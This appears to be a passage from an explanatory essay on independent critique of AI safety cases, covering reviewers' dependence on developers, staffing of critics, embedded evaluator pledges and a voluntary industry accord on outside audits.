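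Even a tough reviewer may depend on what the developer chooses to show her. BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was finished, so it did not need to argue that the open hazards were harmless. An AI company could leave out an unfavourable test, or keep revising its report without changing the model until the reviewer had no more objections. A reviewer has some protection if she can choose which records to examine, run tests that the company has not seen and speak to staff without a manager present. She should also keep her original list of objections, so that readers can tell which ones made the system safer and which only improved the wording.

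Critics need skills that authors may lack. Kelly warned that organisations often train people to write safety cases but not to challenge them. Barrett's team included people who knew about system safety, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had not worked on safety cases before. Few people have all this experience, so companies and governments that promise more reviews may struggle to staff them.

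Barrett and colleagues worry that publishing criticism like theirs could discourage developers from releasing safety cases, and they could not have done their review if DeepMind had kept its paper private. If only the companies that publish face criticism, the most secretive companies will look best. Requiring every developer to publish would remove that advantage.

### The pledges on embedded evaluators

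In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pledged to match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could overcome some of the difficulties Barrett's team faced. They could follow a model through its development, ask for missing evidence while there was still time to collect it, and find out how staff used the model in practice. But they could also come to share the company's assumptions. Most of the people who worked on the Nimrod thought the aircraft was safe, despite having plenty of access, so embedded evaluators would still need critics who had not worked with the company.

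How useful the pledges are will depend mainly on who selects and pays the evaluators, what they can see, whether they can publish without permission, and what happens if they object to a release. An evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's approval to publish can help the company correct mistakes but cannot give the public much assurance.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, so the other signatories have now joined Anthropic and OpenAI in promising outside scrutiny. But an auditor may check only that a company followed its own procedures, as Haddon-Cave found auditors of military safety cases tended to do. The accord is also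 voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor who finds a safety case inadequate cannot use the accord to stop a release.
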